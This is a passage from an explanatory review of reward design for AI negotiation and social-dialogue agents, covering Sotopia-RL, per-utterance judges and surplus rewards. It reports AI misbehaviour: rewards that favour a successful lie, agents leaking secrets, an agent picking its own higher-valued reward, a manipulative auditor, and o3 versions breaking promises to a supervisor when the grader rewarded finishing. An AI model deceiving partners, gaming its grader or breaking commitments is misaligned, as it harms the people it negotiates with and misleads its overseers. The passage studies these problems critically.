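| Style rewarded | Advantage | Diversity | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
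| Competitive | 2.92 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The agents clearly differed in the ways expected from their definitions. The push-over always reached a deal but lost by about 3 points, while the competitive agent won by about the same margin. About half of the stubborn agent's moves were repeats. Its advantage was 1.36 with a spread of 2.24, so repetition did not reliably beat Bob, and neither side got anything in 18% of its negotiations.

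The table has no row for an agent trained on points alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the competitive or stubborn behaviour the verdicts added. They may have added less than it seems, because Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues found two years earlier that agents trained on points "badger" their partner with the same unfair proposal until the partner gives in. Such an agent would already satisfy two of the four definitions much of the time.

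Badgering works because Bob learned from people who often settled quickly, and nothing Alice does can change him. In the 2021 experiments, the researchers also tried retraining Bob whenever Alice did something unfamiliar, with a stronger negotiating program supplying his replies. This was meant to let him refuse or break off the talks when she badgered him. A stubborn Alice who reaches agreement 82% of the time with the original Bob might do much worse against a Bob retrained this way.

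### Labels that looked accurate and taught nothing

GPT-3 labelled three of the styles more accurately than the supervised network did. The two were about equally accurate on "versatile", yet the agents trained on GPT-3's labels learned that style much better.

The trained network labelled 96% of negotiations as not versatile. Since 70% really were not versatile, its accuracy must have been between 66% and 74%, depending on how many of its "versatile" labels were correct.

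If 30 of 100 negotiations were versatile, a labeller that always answered no would be right 70 times. A labeller that answered yes to all 30 versatile negotiations, but also to 30 of the other 70, would be right 70 times too.

| | Always no | Generous with yes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average reward for a versatile negotiation | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward for any other negotiation | 0 | 0.43 |

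With the first labeller, every result and the running average are 0, so r − μ is always 0 and Alice's policy never changes. With the second, versatile negotiations earn more on average than the rest, so training moves her towards versatility despite the 30 mistakes. The real network behaved much like the first labeller. At 4%, it would have rewarded about ten of 250 negotiations, and some of those rewards may have been for the wrong behaviour.

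GPT-3 had trouble with "versatile" but was nearly perfect on "stubborn", which is odd because both labels depend on whether Alice repeated a proposal. The explanations may be responsible. In the example Kwon and colleagues print for "versatile", the reason given for answering yes is that Alice suggested different proposals. That would also be true if she asked for the hat, then the balls, then the hat again, which the definition rules out. The explanation for "stubborn" doesn't have this ambiguity.

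GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, shows the same gap between labelling accuracy and agent accuracy. Its labelling accuracy was about 0.75, which is 15 points lower than GPT-3's and 24 points higher than the network's. But its agents were only about 0.3 accurate, 49 points below GPT-3's and slightly worse than the network's. The agents therefore improved only when labelling accuracy rose from about 0.75 to 0.90, not when it rose from about 0.50 to 0.75. Kwon and colleagues expected models larger than GPT-2 to close the gap. They don't break down GPT-2's errors, but an average over four negotiation styles can hide large differences in accuracy between them.

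In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in training. They trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question, just as Alice learned nothing from a constant "no".

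Zhang and colleagues compared a judge that answers true or false on each criterion with one that gives a rating from 0 to 10. When GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, its ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but models trained on the ratings still did better in seven of eight comparisons. With a smaller and weaker judge, they did better in only three of eight. The researchers attribute the advantage largely to ratings separating answers that a true-or-false verdict treats as equal.

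Versatility seems well suited to a rating. An Alice who makes four different proposals and repeats one is more versatile than one who makes the same proposal five times, but a yes-or-no judge that applies the definition gives both of them 0. Kwon and colleagues list the binary verdict as a limitation of their method and suggest using the probability that the language model assigns to each word of its answer, so that a low-probability yes would earn a smaller reward than a high-probability one.

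### Changing the prompt

A method that relies on users' own words should not depend too heavily on which words they choose. Kwon and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt for "stubborn" one part at a time.

| What changed | Variants | Average labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The original prompt | 0.97 |
| The keyword | "Headstrong", "obstinate", "froward" | 0.91 |
| The example negotiations | Mixed answers, all yes, all no | 0.93 |
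| The explanations | A good set, a poor set, none | 0.79 |
| – | Supervised network | 0.58 |

GPT-3 performed well with "froward", a word that few users would think of, and with three examples that all had the same answer. The explanations mattered most. The 0.79 is an average over three variants, one of which used good explanations. If that variant did as well as the original prompt, the other two averaged only 0.70.

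GPT-3 evidently learned much of what counts as stubbornness from the reasons in the prompt, and less from the word or the negotiations themselves. Its own reasoning can't have helped, because the examples taught it to write the verdict before the reason, and a language model can't revise what it has already written. Giving the verdict first may not hurt, though. In Zhang and colleagues' question-answering tasks, a verdict followed by a critique produced the best-trained models in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that writing the critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

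The test covered only one style, which was easy because the explanation can state the whole rule in a few words. It also changed only the keyword in the question. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 current judges two wordings of the same instruction and checked whether the verdicts agreed. After subtracting the disagreement that judges show even on identical prompts, they found that rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, about three times as much as on the next most sensitive task. So a graded reward for versatility might teach Alice more than a verdict does, but it would probably also depend more on how the user phrased the request.

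### Ten users and their own styles

Kwon and colleagues also tried the method without any formula to check it against, in a pilot study with ten users.

Each user picked a style, either one of the four or one of their own, without seeing the researchers' definitions. Four users chose styles such as polite, considerate, compromising or push-over, two chose versatile, and four chose styles such as stubborn, competitive or ambitious. The users then looked through ten negotiations by an agent trained only on points and selected three as examples. For each, they said whether Alice showed their style and briefly explained why. The researchers put these answers into GPT-3's prompt and trained an agent on its verdicts.

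They also trained a second agent for each user on that user's answers with every yes and no swapped. Both agents bargained in the same ten test negotiations, and the user rated how well Alice matched the chosen style, from 1 to 5. The agent trained on the real answers averaged 3.72 and the one trained on the swapped answers averaged 1.56, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

So GPT-3 could pick up a style from three examples in a user's own words, including styles such as "considerate" that the researchers had not defined. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the method's main promise, but it rests on ratings from only ten people.

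The comparison favors the agent trained to show the user's style, because the second agent was rewarded for *not* showing it, so its low score was expected. Without ratings for an agent trained only on points, or for one trained by the supervised network, we can't tell how much of the 3.72 is due to GPT-3's verdicts. A user who asked for a competitive agent might have given an Alice trained only on points a 3.5. That seems less likely for "polite", although politeness is hard to express with only five coded moves.

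The users also read transcripts in which they could recognise a style, but they did not bargain with either agent. They therefore did not find out what it is like to negotiate with a stubborn Alice, or whether they would have given in to her.

Today a user can often tell a language model how to bargain instead of training it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had Claude models buy and sell their real belongings in an office marketplace. In an interview beforehand, some asked for a friendly approach and others for a tough one. One wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy, and it did so at length.

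Negotiating aggressively had no measurable benefit. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the difference was not statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for this. They were no more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers paid no less. The choice of model mattered more. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Claude Opus 4.5 sold it than when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

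## Scoring each utterance with a language-model judge

GPT-3 judged each negotiation as a whole, so all of Alice's moves received the same reward or punishment. This works less well in ordinary conversation, where an agent can say almost anything instead of choosing from five coded moves. Suppose an agent persuades a friend to watch a comedy after telling a joke, giving a compliment and offering to buy drinks. If a judge gives the conversation 9 out of 10, the agent can't tell from that score which of the three persuaded the friend. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

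In mathematics, a correct answer usually requires correct steps, so the answer is good evidence about the steps. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SOTOPIA-RL* that the outcome of a conversation is weaker evidence about its individual utterances. A misleading claim can win a negotiator a better deal, and small talk that gets nothing done may keep the other person negotiating. They therefore have a language model read the finished conversation and score each utterance separately.

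### Role-plays with private goals

The conversations take place in Sotopia, a role-playing environment from 2023. Two language models each play a character with a background and a goal that the other can't see. In one scenario, Naomi and Sophia are camping on a cold night with a single blanket, and Naomi wants Sophia to share it. The characters alternate for up to 20 turns in total, and either can leave early. An utterance can also be a gesture, such as a smile or a hug. The full test set has 90 scenarios, and the 14 most difficult make up the hard set.

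Afterwards, a judge scores each character on seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives the scores for Donovan, a character in an example that Yu and colleagues show to their human raters. Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy film with him.

| Dimension | Range | What it measures | Donovan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved the private goal | 9 |
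| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the character behaved naturally | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the character learned something new and important | 2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 3 |
| Material benefits | −5 to 5 | Whether the character gained or lost money or goods | −1 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away a secret | 0 |
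| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke a moral rule or a law | 0 |

Donovan loses a point on material benefits because he offers to buy Noah a bubble tea. He does not reveal his secret, which is that he has released classified government information online. His average of 3.1 is respectable because two of the seven scores cannot be above zero.

In a price negotiation, a program could compute the reward from the deal, but no program can compute whether a friendship has improved, so GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 general-purpose model, scores each utterance.

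### Dividing up the credit

Let G be the goal score for a whole conversation. GPT-4o reads the conversation to the end and rates the importance of each of the agent's utterances: 0 for no effect on the goal, 1 or 2 for a moderate effect and 3 for a large one. If A is this rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the utterance earns

r = G × A.

The ratings don't have to add up to 1, so several utterances in a successful conversation can each earn nearly the full score.

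Yu and colleagues repeat this for the other dimensions. Because the dimensions have different ranges, they rescale the rewards on each one so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

r̃ = (r − min) / (max − min).

The final reward for an utterance is a weighted average over N dimensions, (w₁r̃₁ + … + w_N r̃_N)/N. The version that worked best used three dimensions (goal, relationship and knowledge) with equal weights.

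Here is an example with invented numbers. Mia wants at least $100 for her old bicycle.

1. She asks Leo about his new job, and he mentions that it is a long way from home.
2. She tells him that another buyer has offered $120, which is untrue. He replies that he needs a bicycle by Monday.
3. She offers it to him for $110 with a lock included, and he accepts.

GPT-4o gives Mia 9 for her goal, 2 for the relationship and 3 for knowledge. It then rates the importance of her utterances, which leads to these rewards:

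| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the job | 9 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × ⅔ = 2 | 0.67 |
| False claim about a buyer | 9 × 1 = 9 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × ⅓ = 1 | 0.50 |
| Offer with a lock | 9 × ⅔ = 6 | 2 × ⅔ = 1.33 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 0.44 |

The lie scores highest when only the goal counts. When three dimensions count, it scores below the friendly question but still above the honest offer. Other numbers would change this order, but the instructions to GPT-4o do favour a successful lie. Under them, GPT-4o rates how critical an utterance was, and explicitly not how good it was. They also define an effective utterance as one that gets a positive response from the other character.

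The example rescales rewards using the lowest and highest values from a single conversation. The published formula can be read this way, but then the rescaled rewards don't depend on the conversation's outcome. If Mia had scored only 3 for her goal with the same importance ratings, her goal rewards would be 0, 3 and 2, which still rescale to 0, 1 and 0.67. Yu and colleagues want utterances in failed conversations to earn less than those in successful ones, so the rescaling has to use the lowest and highest values in the whole training set. If those are 0 and 10, the lie earns 0.9 for the goal in the successful conversation and 0.3 in the failed one.

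### A reward model that sees only the past

GPT-4o labels utterances after seeing how the partner responded. During reinforcement learning, the agent writes new utterances that the partner has not yet answered, so Yu and colleagues train a reward model to predict the label from the agent's goal, the conversation so far and the new utterance.

The reward model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and GPT-4o's label. When the same situation can turn out in different ways, the best prediction is the average label. Suppose Mia's lie works in 70% of similar conversations, where it earns 0.5, and annoys the buyer in the other 30%, where it earns 0.1. The best prediction is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. The reward for lying therefore depends on how gullible the partners were in the labelled conversations, in which GPT-4o played both sides.

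The agent and the reward model both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. For reinforcement learning, the researchers split conversations into separate situations. In each situation, the agent writes 16 possible utterances, the reward model scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

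The partner never answers any of the 16 utterances, so training takes only about a day on eight graphics processors, but the agent learns nothing directly about the consequences of what it says. It can learn about them only through the reward model, which draws on the scores GPT-4o gave to utterances in finished conversations.

One experiment supports this account. When GPT-4o labelled each utterance using only the conversation before it, the trained agent scored 6.69 for goal completion on the hard set, slightly below the 6.76 of an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o. When the labels were based on the whole conversation, including what happened after the utterance, the agent scored 7.81.

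### Scores and ablations

With GPT-4o as its partner, the Sotopia-RL agent scored 7.17 for goal completion on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the same roles. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent that only copied GPT-4o could at best have matched its scores.

However, the agent's lead over GPT-4o is small. In a later comparison of different partners, the same method paired with GPT-4o scored 7.39 on the hard set. This differs from the earlier score for what appears to be the same pairing by more than the agent's lead. On the full set, the agent did not come first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42, and EPO, an earlier method in which a separate model suggests strategies, scored 8.41. Yu and colleagues also leave AMPO, a stronger method that scored 7.50 on the hard set, out of their main comparison. AMPO reasons at length before speaking, using more than 640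 tokens (words or parts of words) per utterance, and they consider this unfair to an agent that answers directly.

The researchers tested which parts of the method matter by changing only the reward. In these tests, the partner was the agent trained only to imitate GPT-4o.

| What the training rewarded | Goal score, hard set |
|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| Goal, with the same reward for every utterance | 5.61 |
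| Goal, with all the credit for one decisive utterance | 6.64 |
| Goal, with the score divided among the utterances | 6.74 |
| Goal, with each utterance rated separately | 7.21 |
| Knowledge, with each utterance rated separately | 6.93 |
| Relationship, with each utterance rated separately | 7.24 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge, rated separately | 7.81 |

An agent given the same reward for every utterance, roughly as in Alice's training, did worse than one trained without reinforcement learning. Of the four ways of assigning credit for the goal, only rating each utterance separately improved on imitation.

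Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score as much as rewarding the goal did. This makes sense because many Sotopia goals depend on the other character's cooperation, but it also means that the judge's goal and relationship scores partly measure the same thing.

The advantage of combining three dimensions is less certain. Yu and colleagues write that the choice of weights has little effect, but doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the score from 7.81, the result with equal weights, to between 7.05 and 7.41. Doubling the goal's weight gave 7.05, which is also below the 7.21 for the goal alone. That mixture lies between equal weights and the goal alone, so it would normally score between them, and chance differences between training runs may therefore be large. Adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered the score to 6.30. Believability was already about 9 for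 every agent, so it could hardly distinguish a good utterance from a bad one.

Yu and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. The imitation-trained agent wrote several candidate utterances at each turn, and a reward model picked the best. The combined reward raised the goal score only from 6.76 to 6.85, sixth among eight reward models, though it should have helped most if it were the most accurate guide. The reward model that divided the goal score among the utterances did best, at 7.20, although agents trained on it had gained nothing. This test differs from training a new policy, which can lead the agent to utterances that the imitator would rarely produce. Still, the result makes it harder to credit the 7.81 to better judgements of individual utterances.

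### Rewarding progress at each turn

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, argue that it makes little sense to measure every utterance by the final goal, because utterances have different purposes, such as building trust with a greeting or closing a deal with an offer. Their agent, which also starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first thinks about the situation and writes a strategy that includes an objective for the next utterance, such as rebuilding a friend's trust. It then uses the strategy to write the utterance.

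Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, estimates how far the goal has been achieved before and after each utterance, using a score from 0 to 10. The researchers divide any increase in the score by the largest increase still possible, and any decrease by the largest possible decrease, then convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

- Progress from 6 to 8 covers half the remaining distance and earns 0.75.
- Progress from 2 to 4 covers a quarter of it and earns 0.63.
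- No change earns 0.5.
- A fall from 6 to 3 loses half of what the agent had and earns 0.25.

These estimates are noisy. Wang and colleagues took 50 conversations and made eight versions of each with trivial changes, such as an extra space or a different punctuation mark. The judge's scores for versions with the same meaning had variances of up to 0.6, or a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points.

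They therefore use the progress score only when it seems to distinguish between the candidates. At each turn, the agent writes eight candidate utterances. If the variance of their progress scores exceeds 0.3, those scores determine the reward. Otherwise, the reward depends on the judge's rating of how well each utterance follows the strategy. For example, four scores of 6 and four of 7 have a variance of 0.25, so the strategy rating would be used. Since trivial edits can produce a variance of 0.6, some noise will still be treated as a real difference. In both cases, the researchers multiply the reward by a factor that falls when the agent repeats word pairs from its previous turn.

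The strategy has its own reward. The judge predicts how well the strategy will work on a scale from 0 to 5, subtracting points if it would leak a secret, damage the relationship or break a social rule, and gives up to 2 more points for completeness. The strategy also gets credit for the progress made by an utterance based on it.

| Goal score, with GPT-4o as the partner | Full set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
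| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| AMPO | 8.60 | 7.50 |
| Two-stage agent, imitation only | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Two-stage agent, rewarded only for the goal | 8.56 | 7.23 |
| Two-stage agent, full method | 8.78 | 7.65 |

Imitation and writing out a strategy brought the agent close to Sotopia-RL before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the full reward then added 0.54 on the hard set, compared with 0.12 when only the goal was rewarded. The two most valuable parts were the progress reward for utterances and the judge's prediction of how a strategy would turn out. A separate run of the full method scored 7.63. Removing either of these parts lowered the score to about 7.2, while removing the reward for following the strategy lowered it by only 0.13.

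Wang and colleagues also tried letting the agent choose its own reward. Along with each strategy, the agent predicted whether the turn was mainly about the goal or mainly social. It received the progress score for goal turns and the strategy rating for social ones. After about 50 training steps, it called every turn social. The researchers suspect this happened because the strategy rating runs from 1 to 5 and the progress score only from 0 to 1. The agent had apparently learned to choose the reward with the higher values, and it finished with scores of 8.10 and 7.05, lower than before reinforcement learning.

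### GPT-4o as teacher and examiner

In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o wrote the conversations that the agent imitated, labelled the utterances for the reward model, played the partner in the main comparison and graded the result. If GPT-4o overrates long or warm replies, it will reward them when labelling and then count them as success when grading.

The labels are fairly reliable. Other language models gave the utterances similar ratings, with correlations above 0.7. Four people also rated the utterances in 20 conversations. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.82 on average and with GPT-4o's at 0.71.

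Yu and colleagues then had GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B grade the finished agents on the hard set. All four scored Sotopia-RL higher than imitation, by 0.86 to 1.49 points, compared with 1.05 when GPT-4o was the grader. So the gain isn't specific to GPT-4o's grading.

The lead over imitation depends more on the partner. It was 1.48 with GPT-4o, but only 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, the agent's average over all seven dimensions was lower than imitation's, 3.24 against 3.35. DeepSeek and Claude may be harder to persuade, or the agent may have learned to deal mainly with characters who talk like GPT-4o.

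As a check on what the models might have in common, four internal human annotators graded 28 hard conversations per method, with two annotators for each conversation. They did not know which method had produced which agent. In the table, Sotopia-π is an earlier method that trains an agent on its own best conversations.

| Goal score, hard set | GPT-4o's grade | Human grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
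| Goal only, each utterance rated | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People ranked the methods in the same order as GPT-4o but gave lower grades throughout. Their grades confirmed the benefit of scoring each utterance, as they graded the goal-only agent 0.39 higher than Sotopia-π, and GPT-4o graded it 0.37 higher. Adding the two extra dimensions raised GPT-4o's grade by 0.60 but the human grade by only 0.09, which could easily be chance with only 28 conversations per method.

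Length might explain part of the disagreement. The average utterance grew from 37 words after imitation to 52 with the goal reward and 77 with all three rewards. Yu and colleagues present this as an improvement, because trained agents sometimes fall back on short stock replies. But training on a judge that favours long answers would also be expected to lengthen utterances. Separating the two explanations would require comparing agents whose utterances are equally long.

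Wang and colleagues reduced the circularity by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the rewards and GPT-4o for the final grades, to prevent reward hacking. GPT-4o still played the agent's partner and supplied the conversations the agent learned to imitate. Their human evaluation was narrower. It compared three versions of the same agent, whose two stages had been trained together or one after the other, and did not include Sotopia-RL or any other method. Three linguistics students jointly picked the best strategy and the best reply in 50 situations, and they preferred joint training.

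### High scores and the other person

A high goal score means the judge rated the agent as having achieved its goal. Naomi can score 10 even if Sophia is cold all night, as long as they stay friends. None of Naomi's seven scores measures how far Sophia achieved her own goal.

Honesty isn't a dimension either. A lie could lower an agent's score for social rules, and that score barely changed on the full set, from −0.06 after imitation to −0.08 after Sotopia-RL. But Sotopia-RL does not include social rules in its reward, and a judge may fail to identify a bluff as untrue or may treat it as normal haggling. Yu and colleagues also ran two safety tests, in which the agent produced toxic text no more often than the imitation-trained one and answered common-sense moral questions equally well. Neither test involves a conversation in which lying would help the agent. Yu and colleagues acknowledge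 that current tests may miss manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

The average secret score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 on the full set, and from 0 to −0.26 on the hard set. Agents rewarded for only one dimension hardly leaked anything. Changing the weights of the three combined dimensions lowered the full-set score further, to between −0.74 and −1.31. An agent that writes twice as much has more chances to reveal a secret, and confiding in someone can build a relationship. The reward did not discourage these leaks. The average over the seven dimensions still rose, from 3.55 to 3.94, because better scores for the goal, the relationship and knowledge outweighed the lower secret score.

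That average is a poor summary for someone who has told an agent a secret, which in real use might be the highest price they are willing to pay.

Wang and colleagues take secrets and social rules into account when they reward a strategy, which should help if the judge detects the problem in advance. They also say they reward only task completion, not influence over people. This distinction is hard to maintain in Sotopia, where the task is often to influence someone.

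### Gaming the judge

Yu and colleagues say their agent did not hack its reward. They define reward hacking as improvement that appears only with a particular partner or judge, or that does not carry over to people. The result is mostly reassuring by this standard, although the gain shrinks with some partners and the extra dimensions impressed people very little. A test with several language-model judges can't rule out a preference that all of them share.

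Laidlaw and colleagues count an agent as hacking its reward only if it ends up worse than an ordinary base policy by the true standard. Sotopia-RL does no worse than Sotopia-π if the true standard is human grades for goal completion, but it does worse than a policy trained by imitation if the standard is how well an agent protects its user's secrets. Whether it meets the condition for hacking therefore depends on what the user wanted.

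The case for using several dimensions is that an utterance which games one score will often lose on another. Flattery may please the judge of the relationship without advancing the goal. Averaging also reduces random errors. If three scores each have an error with variance σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3.

If the errors in three scores are independent and each has variance σ², the error in their average has variance σ²/3. If each pair of errors has a correlation ρ of 0.7, the variance is 0.8σ², so averaging reduces it by only a fifth. In Sotopia-RL, the same model supplies all three scores, so their errors may well be correlated. Still, the combined labels had a lower variance than the separate ones, and training on them was slower but more stable in its later stages.

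Averaging several dimensions doesn't reduce a bias they share. If a long utterance gets an undeserved 0.2 on each of three dimensions, its average is also 0.2 too high. Using several dimensions therefore protects against an error specific to one of them, but not against a shared bias or, as with secrets, against harm on a dimension left out of the reward.

Asking the judge a different question may help more. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to interview other language models and uncover hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then gave it a yes-or-no reward for investigating a model with a behaviour they had planted. The auditor became aggressive and manipulative, and stated conclusions it had not established.

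The auditor did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the better one. Exaggerated claims are presumably easier to spot beside a sober report on the same evidence. The researchers still had to train it on some models with nothing hidden, because otherwise it raised too many false alarms. When half of the training used such models, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

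A similar comparison would be possible in Sotopia, with a judge reading two conversations from the same scenario. Some scenarios could also reward the agent for accepting that it should not get its way. Comparing conversations in pairs would not remove a judge's consistent preference for longer ones.

### Learning what the grader wants

When a judge rewards considerate behavior, training might make an agent considerate, or it might teach the agent to work out what the judge rewards and do that. The transcripts look the same in both cases until the judge's criteria change.

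*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two dispositions apart. It calls the second *reward-seeking*, meaning that the model has some representation of its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw in its reward out of habit, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeker may also behave well, as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

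The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents imply that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that another authority, such as the user or the developer's leadership, wants the opposite. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The difference in how often the two copies show the behaviour is the *grader gap*:

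The measure is the rate when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, minus the rate when the grader opposes it and the other authority favours it.

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the other authority has a negative gap. If the documents merely draw attention to a behaviour, both copies should show more of it, so the effect cancels out. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

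They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these figures:

| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Grader gap |
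|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty, and usually broke it otherwise. In 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader also grew during training, while gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Redwood Research had trained another version to hack its reward, and its grader gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood judged to have internalised hacking less strongly.

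The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Nobody has measured the grader gap of a Sotopia agent. It would be worth measuring because both Naomis would get better grades from five judges, so those grades don't distinguish them. An agent that has learned to track the judge's preferences might stop considering the partner's feelings, or start guarding secrets, as soon as it believed those preferences had changed.

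Varied training may be more likely to produce such an agent, because working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, while a habit suited to one environment helps only there. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Sotopia-RL trains in a single environment with the same three scores throughout, so this argument suggests that its agents are more likely to pick up a narrow habit, such as writing longer utterances, than a general tendency to work out what the judge rewards. Most arguments of this kind are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers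 can compare and test such arguments quantitatively.

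## Rewards computed from the deal itself

A price negotiation ends in a number, so a program can score it using arithmetic instead of a language model. Researchers trained negotiating agents this way years before any language model could judge a negotiation.

Lewis and colleagues rewarded DealOrNoDeal agents with the points they got from the final division. Like Alice, the agents first learned to imitate people, but they negotiated in ordinary English. Agents trained only to imitate were too willing to compromise. They averaged 5.4 points out of 10 against another imitator, while agents also trained on points averaged 7.1 against the same kind of opponent.

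When both agents learned at once, their messages drifted away from English. Facebook's *Deal or no deal training AI bots to negotiate* reports that they "developed their own language for negotiating". Points depend only on the division, so the agents can use any code they both understand. To prevent this, the researchers kept one agent fixed while the other learned, and followed every four rounds of reinforcement learning with a round of imitation.

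This kept the messages fluent, but the agents picked up tactics that worked better against a model imitating people than against people. They kept repeating the same demand, as later agents trained on points did. Some opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Others pretended to want worthless items so they could later "concede" them.

People often preferred to walk away with nothing. A third of their negotiations with the agent trained on points ended without a deal, compared with a quarter for the imitator. As a result, the agent trained on points averaged 4.3 points against people, less than the imitator's 4.7. An agent without reinforcement learning had the best average, 5.2. Before each reply, it simulated how the conversation might continue.

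### The buyer's share of the surplus

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to haggle over the price of a single product. They rewarded it for its share of the *surplus*, the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept.

Each reply contains reasoning hidden from the other side, a message in ordinary English, and a coded action, such as an offer of $35 or an acceptance. The program reads prices only from the action, so it doesn't have to interpret messages such as "I could maybe do 35".

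In one negotiation, the seller first reasons that $25 is less than its cost of $23.24, then corrects itself. If sellers sometimes mistook a price below their cost for one above it and sold at a loss, the buyer could learn to exploit the error. The environment therefore intercepts any seller reply that breaks the cost limit or the format, so every completed deal at least covers the seller's cost.

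If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the final price, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

clipped to between −1 and 1. No deal earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the format, the negotiation stops and it gets −1.

With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. With a budget of $30 and a cost of $40, no price suits both sides. A deal at $40 then earns −10/10, or −1, and a deal at $60 earns −3, which is clipped to −1. The reward is −1 whenever the budget is below the cost, because the buyer's loss is at least as large as the gap between budget and cost that it is divided by. The penalty is therefore flat, although Liu and colleagues call it directional, and a buyer who overpays by 50 cents can get the same reward as one who overpays by $100.

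A flat penalty is enough to teach the buyer to walk away, since 0 is better than −1. Each of these impossible negotiations scores either 0 or −1, so the buyer's average of −0.44 before training means about 44% of them ended in a deal over budget or a breach of the rules. Training brought the average close to 0.

Other researchers have scored failed negotiations differently. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, first trained agents to imitate sample negotiations. This roughly doubled the agents' share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then recovered the deals but lost some of the extra surplus. The researchers attribute that loss to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to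 Negotiate?*, gave their sellers −0.3 for no deal and at least 0 for any contract, however bad. That reward suits a user with no alternative, but not one who could sell to somebody else.

### From low offers to closed deals

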